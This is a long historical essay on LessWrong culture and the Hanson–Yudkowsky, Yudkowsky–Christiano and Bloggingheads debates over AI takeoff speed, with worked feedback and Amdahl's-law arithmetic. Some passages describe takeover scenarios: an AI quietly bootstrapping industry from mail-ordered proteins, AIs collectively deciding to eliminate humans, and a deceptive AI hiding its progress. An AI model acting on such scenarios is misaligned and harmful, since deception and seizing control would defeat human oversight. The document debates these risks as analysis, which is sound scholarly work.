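Another reader added that the most valuable part of scientific training is watching your own carefully built models fail "nine times out of ten". A graduate student answered that he spent most of his days programming tools for sociologists. Yudkowsky said he would write a thesis if a degree still required only an original contribution and mastery of a field.

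These replies are about universities and don't address poke's main premise, that the ideas had not yet been put to a test they could fail. The objection anticipated later work, in which researchers test working systems for the behaviour that early writers could only deduce.

Years later Yudkowsky wrote that you should show people they are wrong before you discuss their biases, even if they think the Sun goes round the Earth. His own earlier post had not quite followed this rule.

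### When an answer clicks into place

After Yudkowsky's 2008 video dialogue with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote that as he listened, particular blog posts "clicked into place" as answers or challenges to almost every claim Lanier made. He said the same had happened during the dialogue with Horgan. The effect was weaker in his own conversations, and he guessed that Yudkowsky's replies on screen were prompting him.

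A reader like this could follow a fast conversation, spot a familiar mistake and recall a worked-out reply to it. The replies were also consistent with one another, which improvised replies often aren't. But the click is a feeling of resemblance, which Yudkowsky had warned against in the post on absurdity. Further down the same thread, another commenter argued that Lanier hadn't been calling any particular belief false, but had meant that science works poorly on a question with too many unknowns at once. A listener matching claims to posts would tend to hear a familiar error and miss that point.

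### Half a million words of homework

"Read the Sequences" became a stock reply to objections on LessWrong, and critics outside the site joked that it was LessWrong's way of swearing at people. A newcomer who wanted to object had a lot to read first. A moderator's draft in the comments on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from April 2023, put the core readings at over half a million words, which would take more than 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

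Members disagreed about how much this mattered. Defenders said that people didn't have to agree with the posts but should avoid making everyone repeat the basics, and that anyone who had understood a sequence and still disagreed would be welcome. One recommended naming the exact post that dealt with the objection, which is much fairer than dismissing the objection with a link to the whole collection. A link to the right page can answer an objection as well as a new reply can, provided that somebody has checked that the page deals with the premise in question.

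One member who wanted stricter rules was tired of people asking whether an AI wouldn't know what is right better than humans do. He conceded that some critics had read everything and had intelligent things to say, but he found it hard to tell them from the rest. He admitted that he therefore ignored them all and missed "a lot of good stuff".

### The quarrel over self-doubt

*[SEQ RERUN] The Proper Use of Doubt* summarises Yudkowsky's view that a doubt should lead you either to drop a belief or to confirm it, and that it is no longer useful once it can do neither. He also told readers to take no pride in confessing their biases.

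In August 2010 a LessWrong member attacked this in a long post on the importance of self-doubt. The member argued that people fit new facts into whatever story flatters them, so they need a reward for noticing that they are wrong. Someone who is proud of doubting himself has some consolation when the evidence goes against him, and without that pride he will explain the evidence away.

The writer also believed that Yudkowsky saw himself as close to the most important person in history, and said that most acquaintances outside the site who had heard of him thought he had delusions of grandeur. The writer based this belief partly on Yudkowsky not answering a comment that asked about it, which is weak evidence. When a reader pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky had doubted his own abilities, the writer added a note to the post and became much less sure of the charge. Another reader agreed with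 many of the points but was uncomfortable voting for something so personal. The writer explained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to read private messages.

The post fails as criticism of the AI risk argument because no step of that argument depends on what Yudkowsky thought of himself. It is more relevant to donors, who were paying for his judgement. Its general point about pride is good, and applies especially to a community whose members could quickly name other people's biases. In 2014 the author wrote that the post had carried needless negative connotations and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

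In another thread from that period, a member said that something about the enterprise made outsiders think of a doomsday cult. One reply was "pattern completion", which explains the impression without showing that it is mistaken. A better reply was that a religion may save only its believers, whereas anyone can benefit from the prevention of an AI disaster, including people who scoffed and gave nothing.

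### What votes did to dissent

The people voting on LessWrong largely liked the Sequences, but they did not consistently vote down criticism of them. Hanson's disagreement with the post on true rejections got enough points that the next commenter remarked on it, although that commenter expected to lose points for disagreeing with Hanson. Of two posts whose titles dispute or at least qualify the idea of fictional evidence, one from 2010 had 50 points and one from 2022 had minus 12.

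An objection with a high score could also go unanswered. One critic complained that well-informed objections in the comments were left out when the posts became a book, and that nobody had gone back to answer them. A defender of the site tested this by opening six of the original posts and looking for the first serious objection after a random point in the comments. He found nothing that overturned an important idea and no sign of hostility to the critics. He also found one reasonable counterpoint that had received little attention, and another, on the value of doubts that never get resolved, that he thought was probably correct. Six posts are too few to settle the matter, but his result suggests that objections were more likely to be ignored than attacked.

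People could also use votes against each other. LessWrong's *LW moderation*, an index of posts about running the site, includes an announcement from about 2014 of a ban for "mass downvote harassment". On the present site, votes by established users count for more, up to ten points each. In August 2025, after long disputes about how people should argue on the site, the moderators banned a long-standing member, Said Achmiz, for three years. At the time, one of them looked into the downvotes on his replies and concluded that they came mainly from moderators. These scores don't show how many people sensed the mood of the site and never posted.

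### What survives in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong declined after 2013 as its best-known writers left, and by 2016 some people had declared it dead. A team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. Users kept answering objections with links under the new team. When interest in AI brought a rush of new users in 2023, the moderators announced that they expected participants to have absorbed the Sequences, and that some questions were treated as more settled on the site than elsewhere on the internet. One commenter thought it quite understandable to answer "we can just unplug it" with a link and a request to come back later.

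The moderator who drafted the guidance saw "obvious hazards of groupthink" in rejecting criticism. He suggested someone whose first post on AI fell short should read for about 16 hours and think for about four before trying again. He also advised critics to attack the reasons behind a common view as well as the view itself, and said this would probably earn them upvotes.

The vocabulary has lasted too. Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers to come out of LessWrong, reused Yudkowsky's three cases in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* to explain what is wrong with finding evolution too absurd to think about. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to the post on true rejections, including a November 2025 essay on deferring to others and the notice for a reading group's 83rd meeting in May 2026. Later that month, a long critique of the Achmiz ban appeared on LessWrong, where it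 has 70 points and 93 comments.

During the dispute over the ban, a moderator appealed to the idea of true rejections. Achmiz, who said he had read the Sequences several times, replied that there is usually no single true rejection to find. The moderator agreed, and said that they both had a more nuanced view on this point than the Sequences. Hanson had made the same objection in the comments in 2008.

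## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on how fast AI would take off

Hanson wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky and criticized his posts in the comments. He was an economist who had also spent nine years as a computer researcher. In late 2008 they argued in a long series of posts about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky thought a single project might make the jump within weeks or even hours, a scenario the two nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected many firms to make it together. MIRI later published the posts as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

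Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson wrote on 18 November that their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. So Hanson never claimed that this sudden rise, or "foom", was impossible, and a reader who accepted his figure might still have thought the risk worth some effort.

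### Hanson's argument from tools and growth

On 12 November Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company planned to develop a set of tools that would help improve one another, and to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three occasions in history when such a burst of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

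Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco in 1968. Engelbart wanted computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools, and he foresaw in detail what they would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

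Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools made his engineers more productive but left their brains unchanged. One team's failure can't show that a different kind of self-improvement loop would also fail, although it is a good warning against overestimating what a small group can do by itself.

Hanson also argued from long-run growth. In his view, a faster mode of growth had begun four times: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, the economy would double every week to every month in the next mode. "Soft takeoff" is a misleading name for this, since an economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The scenario was less alarming than Yudkowsky's because no single team would own the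 growth. Farming and industry had spread by copying, and latecomers still gained a lot from them. Hanson thought shared standards and leaking information were good signs for the next transition.

Yudkowsky replied, as he had to Kurzweil's curves, that a trend may not continue when whatever produces it changes. He would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster than human engineers made slower progress. Hanson conceded a 25–50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. A later reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, argues that past averages help people correct a known bias, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but that it isn't obvious they should predict the future in general. Hanson's best defence is in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he argues that economists already study the growth of broadly capable systems, and that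 no other research on growth comes as close to the AI case.

### Yudkowsky's argument from feedback

Yudkowsky thought that throughout history people had used discoveries to make further discoveries, while the human brain doing the work stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would also be improving the intelligence making the discoveries.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 in interest it pays each year. After fifty years, the friend has received $25,000 and still has his $10,000. If he had reinvested every payment at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart resembled the friend who spends the interest, because Engelbart's improvements lacked a strong, sustained feedback loop.

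The argument becomes more exact with the k he sketched for Horgan, the ratio of each gain to the one before. Suppose an AI's first improvement adds 10 points to some measure of its ability to do AI research. If k is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, which total about 45 points after ten improvements and never pass 50. If k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, which total about 260 points after ten improvements and almost 1,900 after twenty.

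When k is above 1, the time people would have to react also depends on how long each round takes. With k at 1.2 and one round a month, the size of the gains grows ninefold in a year. With one round a day, it grows more than 200-fold in a month. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because a few of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give the same 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

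In that paper Yudkowsky set out three cases: a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an explosion with k well above 1 and short rounds. He attributed the middle case roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Yudkowsky had made the middle case sound much less likely in December 2008, when he argued in his post *Hard Takeoff* that self-improvement should either peter out or go foom. He thought a smooth takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

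A commenter named Phil asked how someone who rejected numerical predictions could know that foom would not take six months. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting an exact path. Astronomers can work out how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its path. The distinction is fair, but Yudkowsky had no way to measure the keyhole, which his argument required.

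Another commenter correctly pointed out that the post's equation, dy/dt = my, contains no line between fast and slow growth. Ability y grows in proportion to itself, so every positive m gives exponential growth. A dividing line appears if dy/dt is instead proportional to y raised to some power p. Growth is then slower than exponential when p is below 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time (on paper) when p is above 1. Yudkowsky discussed curves of this general kind in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, and accepted that with weak enough returns, an AI working on itself would progress more slowly than one that did not. *Why AI may not foom*, a critique on LessWrong, called his use of the equations "somewhat handwavey".

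The argument therefore depended on whether research gets harder faster than the AI gets smarter. In the thread for *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom*, a commenter supposed that an AI with an IQ of 100 needs ten years to gain one point, in which case "we'll be waiting a while". Yudkowsky argued against such a slowdown on the grounds that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each step from apelike ancestors to humans. But he admitted that this might not apply at all to AIs that people build.

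### What a series of posts made possible

The blog let the two men correct each other as they argued. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, and asked readers what he had missed. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean dominant, while he himself used it to describe an AI's values and behaviour. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested about ten more, and Hanson added many of them.

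Three days later, Hanson was tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to state his full case, so he wrote a version himself and asked whether it was close enough to deserve a reply. Yudkowsky gave a different version in the comments and apologised twice for rushing it. In a live debate, he would have had to continue with whatever he had managed to say.

They could also check claims against history. In a preliminary exchange in June 2008, Yudkowsky had suggested that inventions such as writing and science, which change how people think, mark the major breaks in human progress. Hanson replied that although writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He could make this strong objection to part of the theory because he had the claim in writing and time to look for exceptions.

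Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts on emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains, and James Miller wrote one called "Billion Dollar Bots". In a review of the e-book, Haggstrom (2013) described the guest posts as critical and praised Hanson and Yudkowsky for being open to the possibility that they were wrong.

The disadvantage was length. The e-book has over 700 pages, and the summary that Kaj Sotala wrote for it takes up 56 of them.

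### Where they talked past each other

Sotala's summary ends with Hanson's and Yudkowsky's differing accounts of their disagreement. Hanson thought they differed mainly about whether growth would be local, and so about how much a mind's architecture matters compared with its content, meaning everything it has learned. He didn't think a single AI could take over the world even with twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness, which together would make it about a million times more effective.

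Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Hanson's models contained only "little black boxes" that were cheaper and more numerous than people but no faster or cleverer. Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had tested such models over decades. Yudkowsky replied that those tests had all been on human beings, and that calling his own concepts "insufficiently vetted" gave him no criterion to meet. Both had a point, because economists had no data on minds that redesign themselves and Yudkowsky had no record of successful predictions from his concepts.

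The trouble began early. In November, Yudkowsky named "recursivity" as one of the factors he paid most attention to, and Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure he understood it. In December, Yudkowsky was still trying to explain the idea, using bonds as an illustration.

They engaged more directly on whether growth would be local. Yudkowsky argued that a group with better software still has to buy its hardware and electricity from other people, which limits how far its improvements can build on one another. Advanced nanotechnology might remove that dependence by letting the group make almost anything on one site. Hanson replied that production does not necessarily become more local over time. Big plants near their inputs are often cheaper, while small ones deliver faster and offer more variety. Hanson also doubted that an AI could build an industry unnoticed. Yudkowsky suggested that it might start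 with a few proteins ordered by post, and Hanson said this showed how extreme an intelligence the scenario assumed.

Sotala added a formula from computing called Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/[(1 − f) + f/n] times faster. For example, if nine tenths of a project becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project becomes only about ten times faster, because the last tenth takes as long as before. The law supports Hanson's argument as long as people or outside suppliers do any essential part of the work, and Yudkowsky's after that.

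Yudkowsky also argued that a slow takeoff might not protect anyone. Even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, the AIs as a group could still surpass people and decide to get rid of them. Hanson thought the AIs would need to preserve the institutions that kept peace among them, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. Yudkowsky believed that much human cooperation rests on honour and internalised morality, which AIs might lack. Hanson said most economists would disagree, at least about large-scale cooperation.

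The debate's oddest argument led Yudkowsky to expect that an AI would take either less than a week or more than a century to become superintelligent. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason why the number of steps needed should fall between those two figures. Phil had already given the best reply in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*. He argued that people would do the early work on the AI, perhaps for years, and then make parts for it, so human timescales would affect the process from the start.

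### The spoken debate at Jane Street

In June 2011 the two men debated in person before a private audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

Hanson reported the votes from the Jane Street debate in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson wrote that he had "won", but warned that the result was probably weak evidence about him because contrarians usually "win" such debates. He had earlier "won" in the same way against the economist Bryan Caplan, whose lead shrank from 42–10 to 25–20. Twenty fewer people voted after the Jane Street debate than before it, so the change in the lead may only reflect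 who stopped voting.

The spoken debate helped narrow the question. Hanson wrote afterwards that the answer depended on how many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remained undiscovered, and how large they were. Yudkowsky pictured a small team building a "brain in a box in a basement", an AI that becomes clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights were missing. He reached this number by comparing what cognitive scientists understood with what they didn't, and admitted it was one of his more intuitive estimates.

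Chimpanzees were Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in architecture can matter enormously. They have almost the same brain areas as people, and evolution had only about five million years to add anything new, yet they play no part in science or the economy. Hanson answered that people pulled ahead by accumulating insights through culture, which language and free hands made possible. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of what supports it, so a big gap in results needn't come from a big difference in brains. Both explanations fit the facts, and a single species that made the jump isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

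Small mistakes were also harder to catch in speech. Yudkowsky told the audience that at a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes 31 seconds and all the time since Socrates about eight hours. The first figure is right, but the second should be about 21 hours, though the error doesn't affect the argument. His 2013 paper gives 20.9 hours for the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death.

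Because audio is hard to skim, a LessWrong member made the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. The member transcribed only Yudkowsky's comments and invited readers to add Hanson's. Until the full transcript appeared, people who preferred reading could find Yudkowsky's side of the debate much more easily than Hanson's.

### Caplan's objection

Caplan responded to the e-book on Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. He argued that clever people don't generally get cleverer over time, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

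A commenter called Carl answered both points. He said that although people can't rewrite their brains, programmers already rewrite software. He also said that a process that levels off may do so far beyond anything in nature, as the development of nuclear weapons and spacecraft did.

We can check the second reply with the model above. If k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 each round, to represent research getting harder, the gains grow at first, then shrink, and the total levels off at about 150 points, or fifteen times the first gain. Caplan was right about the shape of the curve, but the shape alone doesn't show whether it flattens below human ability or far above it.

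Another commenter, Stephen Diamond, noticed that Caplan's critics contradicted one another. Some said that people do make themselves more intelligent, with better study habits and computers. Others said that people can't, and that machines are dangerous because machines could. Caplan's rule, "I'll believe it when I see it", avoids this dispute but is a poor one for something that may do damage as soon as it appears. One reader asked whether Caplan would have said the same about the first atomic bomb.

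### The route neither man expected

Besides the assumption that Caplan had questioned, Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a narrower one, that the feasible ways to build AI were to write the program by hand or to copy a human brain. Hanson thought copying a brain was somewhat more likely to come first, while Yudkowsky favoured writing code. Neither gave much thought to training a large network on human writing, which is how companies built the systems that people now argue about.

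In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, a reader apparently called luzr suspected that a working AI would have a small program that people had already optimised well, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Such an AI might find its own network too complicated to understand and so might struggle to improve itself directly, though it could still build a better successor. Most replies dealt with his side remarks about simulating atoms, but one argued that building a better AI and improving oneself are much the same thing.

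The objection anticipated a later concern, since researchers still struggle to understand what trained networks are doing. It is also relevant to the speed of takeoff. The AI Yudkowsky imagined could edit its own source code, test the change and continue. A developer who wants a substantially better language model usually has to train one, which takes chips, data, electricity and often months. Each round of improvement therefore takes longer, whatever the value of k.

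*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from about 2023, scored the predictions in the e-book that events had already tested and rated Hanson slightly better overall. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson had thought promising. Yudkowsky was also right that AI would make progress before brain copies did.

Hanson predicted better than Yudkowsky how easily AI projects would share improvements. Yudkowsky had expected their designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, as they usually do in a maturing industry, and most developers now use the same basic type of network. A commenter on the review objected that two language models still can't exchange what they know except by training on each other's outputs. That is a good point about AIs trading knowledge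 directly, but methods still spread between companies.

The review also favoured Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's, but the progress of the 2010s depended on much larger machines. In Yudkowsky's favour, a commenter pointed out that developers kept finding better methods that let small models match older ones ten times their size.

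The evidence on content partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. But nobody had to enter the knowledge by hand, and one general design learned about law, medicine and programming from the same training. Another commenter saw this generality, and the early arrival of capable AI, as clearly favoring Yudkowsky.

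### Yudkowsky and Christiano

By 2021 the leading defender of gradual takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Scott Alexander described Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He stated his own view as a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

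Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that smoothly, and that a nuclear reactor with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each have a point. If the first gain is 1 in both cases, the total after 10,000 rounds is about 1,000 when k is 0.999 and about 22 million when k is 1.001, so Yudkowsky is right about where the two processes end up. But after the first 1,000 rounds the totals are about 630 and 1,700. If a round takes a day, those rounds last almost three years, which would leave time for the warning signs that Christiano expected.

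They also returned to the example of chimpanzees. Christiano pointed out that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their skill at science or technology, so it could easily miss a simple change that would have made them much better at both. He argued that companies want their AI to be useful and will look for such changes, which should leave fewer sudden jumps. Alexander found this convincing. Yudkowsky answered that regulation or a deceptive AI might keep gradual progress from showing up in the economy until it was too late.

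Readers moved a little towards Yudkowsky. On the prediction site Metaculus, the forecast for Christiano's version of slow takeoff fell by about 4%, to 69%. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7.

The two men struggled to find a prediction to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected steady progress until shortly before the end. They eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than the other man did. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This fits Yudkowsky's sense that progress would be quick, but Alexander hadn't worked out how the question related to takeoff.

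In September 2021 Yudkowsky had also conceded that deep learning, the method behind today's large networks, had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his forecasts. That is a reasonable conclusion about speed, but the progress came from big companies with big computers rather than from a few insights in a basement, which counts against part of his case.

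### Whether the feedback has started

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to measure progress. In the comments on their debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of predicting text. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 could do things nobody could have foreseen from its score. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought nobody could tell from such a smooth trend when a dangerous ability would appear.

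Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any test already in use, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if those were the wrong ones. This is a fair demand, because a forecast of sudden change is very hard to check if it is consistent with any smooth trend beforehand.

Alexander thought that Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, had probably already made AI research slightly easier. If so, AI that could do part of the research had come before AI that could do all of it, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. If Codex counts as mediocre, the gap is already far longer than a month, but Yudkowsky could reply that a coding assistant doesn't yet improve itself at all.

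World output has not yet doubled within any four-year or one-year period, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. The original question of whether one project could suddenly overpower everyone else also remains open.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines a modern version of the question about k, whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. It also considers whether finding better algorithms requires more and more computing power. If it does, the supply of chips could limit progress even in a laboratory run entirely by AI.

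Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much the remaining human work would limit the speed of research. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration that Yudkowsky feared would therefore come while people were handing over the last tenth of the work.

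## Video dialogues: Horgan, Lanier, Aaronson and Pigliucci

Hanson and Yudkowsky could spend days working out what the other meant by a word, but on Bloggingheads.tv Yudkowsky had about an hour with someone who shared few of his assumptions, and neither could revise what he had said. Yudkowsky recorded several of these diavlogs from 2008 on, and in four of them the other speaker raised objections that people still make. Horgan compared belief in the Singularity to a religion. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that believing in AI leads people to write bad software and dodge blame. Scott Aaronson, who studies the theory of quantum computing, expected human-level AI to take centuries or longer, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci doubted that a mind could run on silicon.

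### Two webcams and a telephone

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched the site in November 2005. In *From blogger to blogginghead*, Zimmer (2007) described two people talking by telephone for an hour on any topic they liked, each facing a computer camera. Zimmer, a science writer, was about to appear with Horgan, who usually shared the Saturday science slot with George Johnson. Conversations could run longer than an hour, and Yudkowsky's with Lanier lasted about 84 minutes.

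The dialogues had no moderator. If a speaker used a word in two senses, only the other speaker could point it out, and that speaker was busy making his own case. Spoken mistakes also stayed in the recording, so when his episode went up, Zimmer (2007), in *Bloggingheads Is Up*, asked readers to check his facts in the comments.

Viewers had to register to comment on Bloggingheads, and much of the argument took place elsewhere. Yudkowsky posted links on Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, and some of the people he talked to did the same on their own blogs. A dialogue could therefore have two or three separate audiences, each discussing it on the blog where one of the speakers usually wrote.

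### Horgan and the charge of religion

People were already comparing the Singularity to a religion when Horgan recorded his dialogue in 2008. In *A satirical rendering of Transhumanism* (2008), a June thread on the community site MetaFilter, one user proposed to "get this over with" and classify transhumanism alongside Raelism and Heaven's Gate. The user said it had a vague doctrine, an unshakable faith in technology, and a leader, Kurzweil. The writer Jonathan Stray called the singularity a buzzword to some people and a religion to others. He cited a 2008 paper in which two scholars of religion reached the same view.

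The comparison can be an argument that people believe in the Singularity because they want to escape death and the world's other problems, so nobody should trust their forecasts. It can also be an argument from experience, since many groups have announced the end of the world and all have been wrong so far.

Yudkowsky gave his clearest reply to the argument about motive in a written interview with Horgan, eight years after their video dialogue. In the video, Horgan had mistaken him for a follower of Kurzweil, as Horgan admitted in 2016, and there was no third participant to correct the mistake. In the interview, Yudkowsky argued that psychoanalysing people is no way to forecast facts. In his view, some people will be escapist whatever the truth about self-improving software, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence about the software.

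Escapists among a forecast's supporters are only weak evidence against it. Suppose a forecast would attract escapists nine times in ten if it were false, and six times in ten if it were true. Finding them among its supporters should then lower a 50% probability that it is true to 40%, and a 10% probability to about 7%. That is a reason for some caution, but not enough to dismiss the forecast.

Yudkowsky compared the charge to telling a child that there are no goblins in the closet because only foolish people believe in goblins. He said the right method is to open the closet and look. Nobody could yet examine a self-improving AI, so he suggested looking at indirect evidence. If human intelligence were close to a ceiling, programmers should have found it harder and harder to improve chess programs once they passed the human level, but they had not. He also argued from population genetics that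 a mutation with a very small benefit rarely spreads through a whole species, so the changes that made human ancestors cleverer must have continued to bring noticeable benefits. Both arguments address intelligence rather than the people who worry about it, though chess is a narrow game and evolving a brain is very different from programming one.

Horgan also complained that the fantasy distracted people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky conceded that MIRI's work would be unnecessary if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods for controlling weaker AIs carried over well to stronger ones, or if every sufficiently advanced AI turned out to be nice. His ability to list ways he could be wrong counts against the comparison with religion. It didn't persuade Horgan, who introduced the interview by citing Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus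 rose from the dead, as two smart people with preposterous beliefs.

The argument from experience is harder to answer. In a LessWrong thread from about 2010, one commenter said that doomsday organisations follow a pattern and that the Singularity Institute shared many of its basic traits. He compared a doomsday cult to a drug addict, whose family can often see what he can't. Another member replied that it was "insane" to insist on arguing from ignorance where you have additional knowledge. Both were partly right. A long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't determine how much to revise that probability in response to specific evidence about machines.

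Lanier took the charge further, saying that believers expect "an afterlife" because they will be "on the inside track when the singularity happens". Commenters in the same thread doubted that anyone thought this. One then recalled meeting only one such person, at a gathering in the San Francisco area, who believed that only people who had helped develop the technology would deserve to benefit from it. Another pointed out that machine intelligence might produce enormous inequality. In that case, the hope of being on the inside track needn't be religious, since early investors in any industry have the same hope.

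After Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue with Horgan, one reader of Yudkowsky's posts told him that Horgan was a sloppy thinker, but that if the contest was over the credibility of AI research, Horgan "got the better of you". The reader advised him to find an answer to the charge of apocalyptic religion, because "it will not be the last time you hear it". Lanier made the same charge within months. In 2009 a commenter on Aaronson's blog recalled that Bloggingheads' own contributors had been outraged when it invited creationists, and wondered why inviting people to talk about the Singularity hadn't caused the same reaction.

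Yudkowsky answered the argument about motive late and in another format. The forecast that sounded most like an article of faith in 2008 was that machines would do original intellectual work, and it has since come true in mathematics. This removes one reason for the comparison but doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and critics can still call that prediction wishful or morbid.

### Lanier on bad software and human responsibility

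Lanier was a pioneer of virtual reality who had been arguing against believers in AI since at least 2000. His dialogue with Yudkowsky came out around the beginning of November 2008. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a viewer's post urging everyone to watch the dialogue, lists its topics: whether people are machines, whether anything exists besides quarks, what is wrong with IQ tests, and Clippy. Clippy was the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office that guessed what users were trying to do and interrupted them with advice, and Lanier considered it a pure expression of AI culture.

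Lanier's case, as one unsympathetic viewer reconstructed it, was that people should reject the idea of human-like AI because those who believed in it had written bad software and probably would continue to. For example, a designer who thinks a program like Clippy understands its user will let it take over decisions that the user could make better. Yudkowsky took Lanier to be claiming that one of Yudkowsky's beliefs was false, and wanted to know which. He also asked whether Lanier could name something untrue that Lanier himself believed. That is a good question for someone who recommends beliefs for their usefulness, but it didn't address Lanier's concern, which was how a belief affects engineers.

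Lanier's more important objection was about blame. Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (1 November 2008) quotes an article in which he wrote that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". He accused "cybernetic totalists", his name for people who see everything as computation, of excusing individuals for the specific things they do. One viewer of the dialogue noticed that he also seemed to blame that autumn's financial crisis largely on financiers with oversimplified models. On this view, a banker who says that the model approved a loan is evading responsibility for it.

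The first half of this case has aged badly. Companies now sell assistants that do roughly what Clippy was supposed to do, and many customers are glad to have them. The second half, about blame, doesn't depend on whether AI works. If anything, it matters more when AI works well, because people are then more willing to leave decisions to it. But Lanier went too far in treating autonomy and abdication as the same thing, since a dog acts on its own and its owner is still liable for the damage it does.

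#### How viewers heard him

Most of the commenters on Overcoming Bias strongly disliked him. They called his thinking unclear and his manner evasive, and complained that he appealed to his own expertise. Twenty minutes in, one commenter wished that his connection would fail so that Yudkowsky could talk alone. Several praised Yudkowsky's patience.

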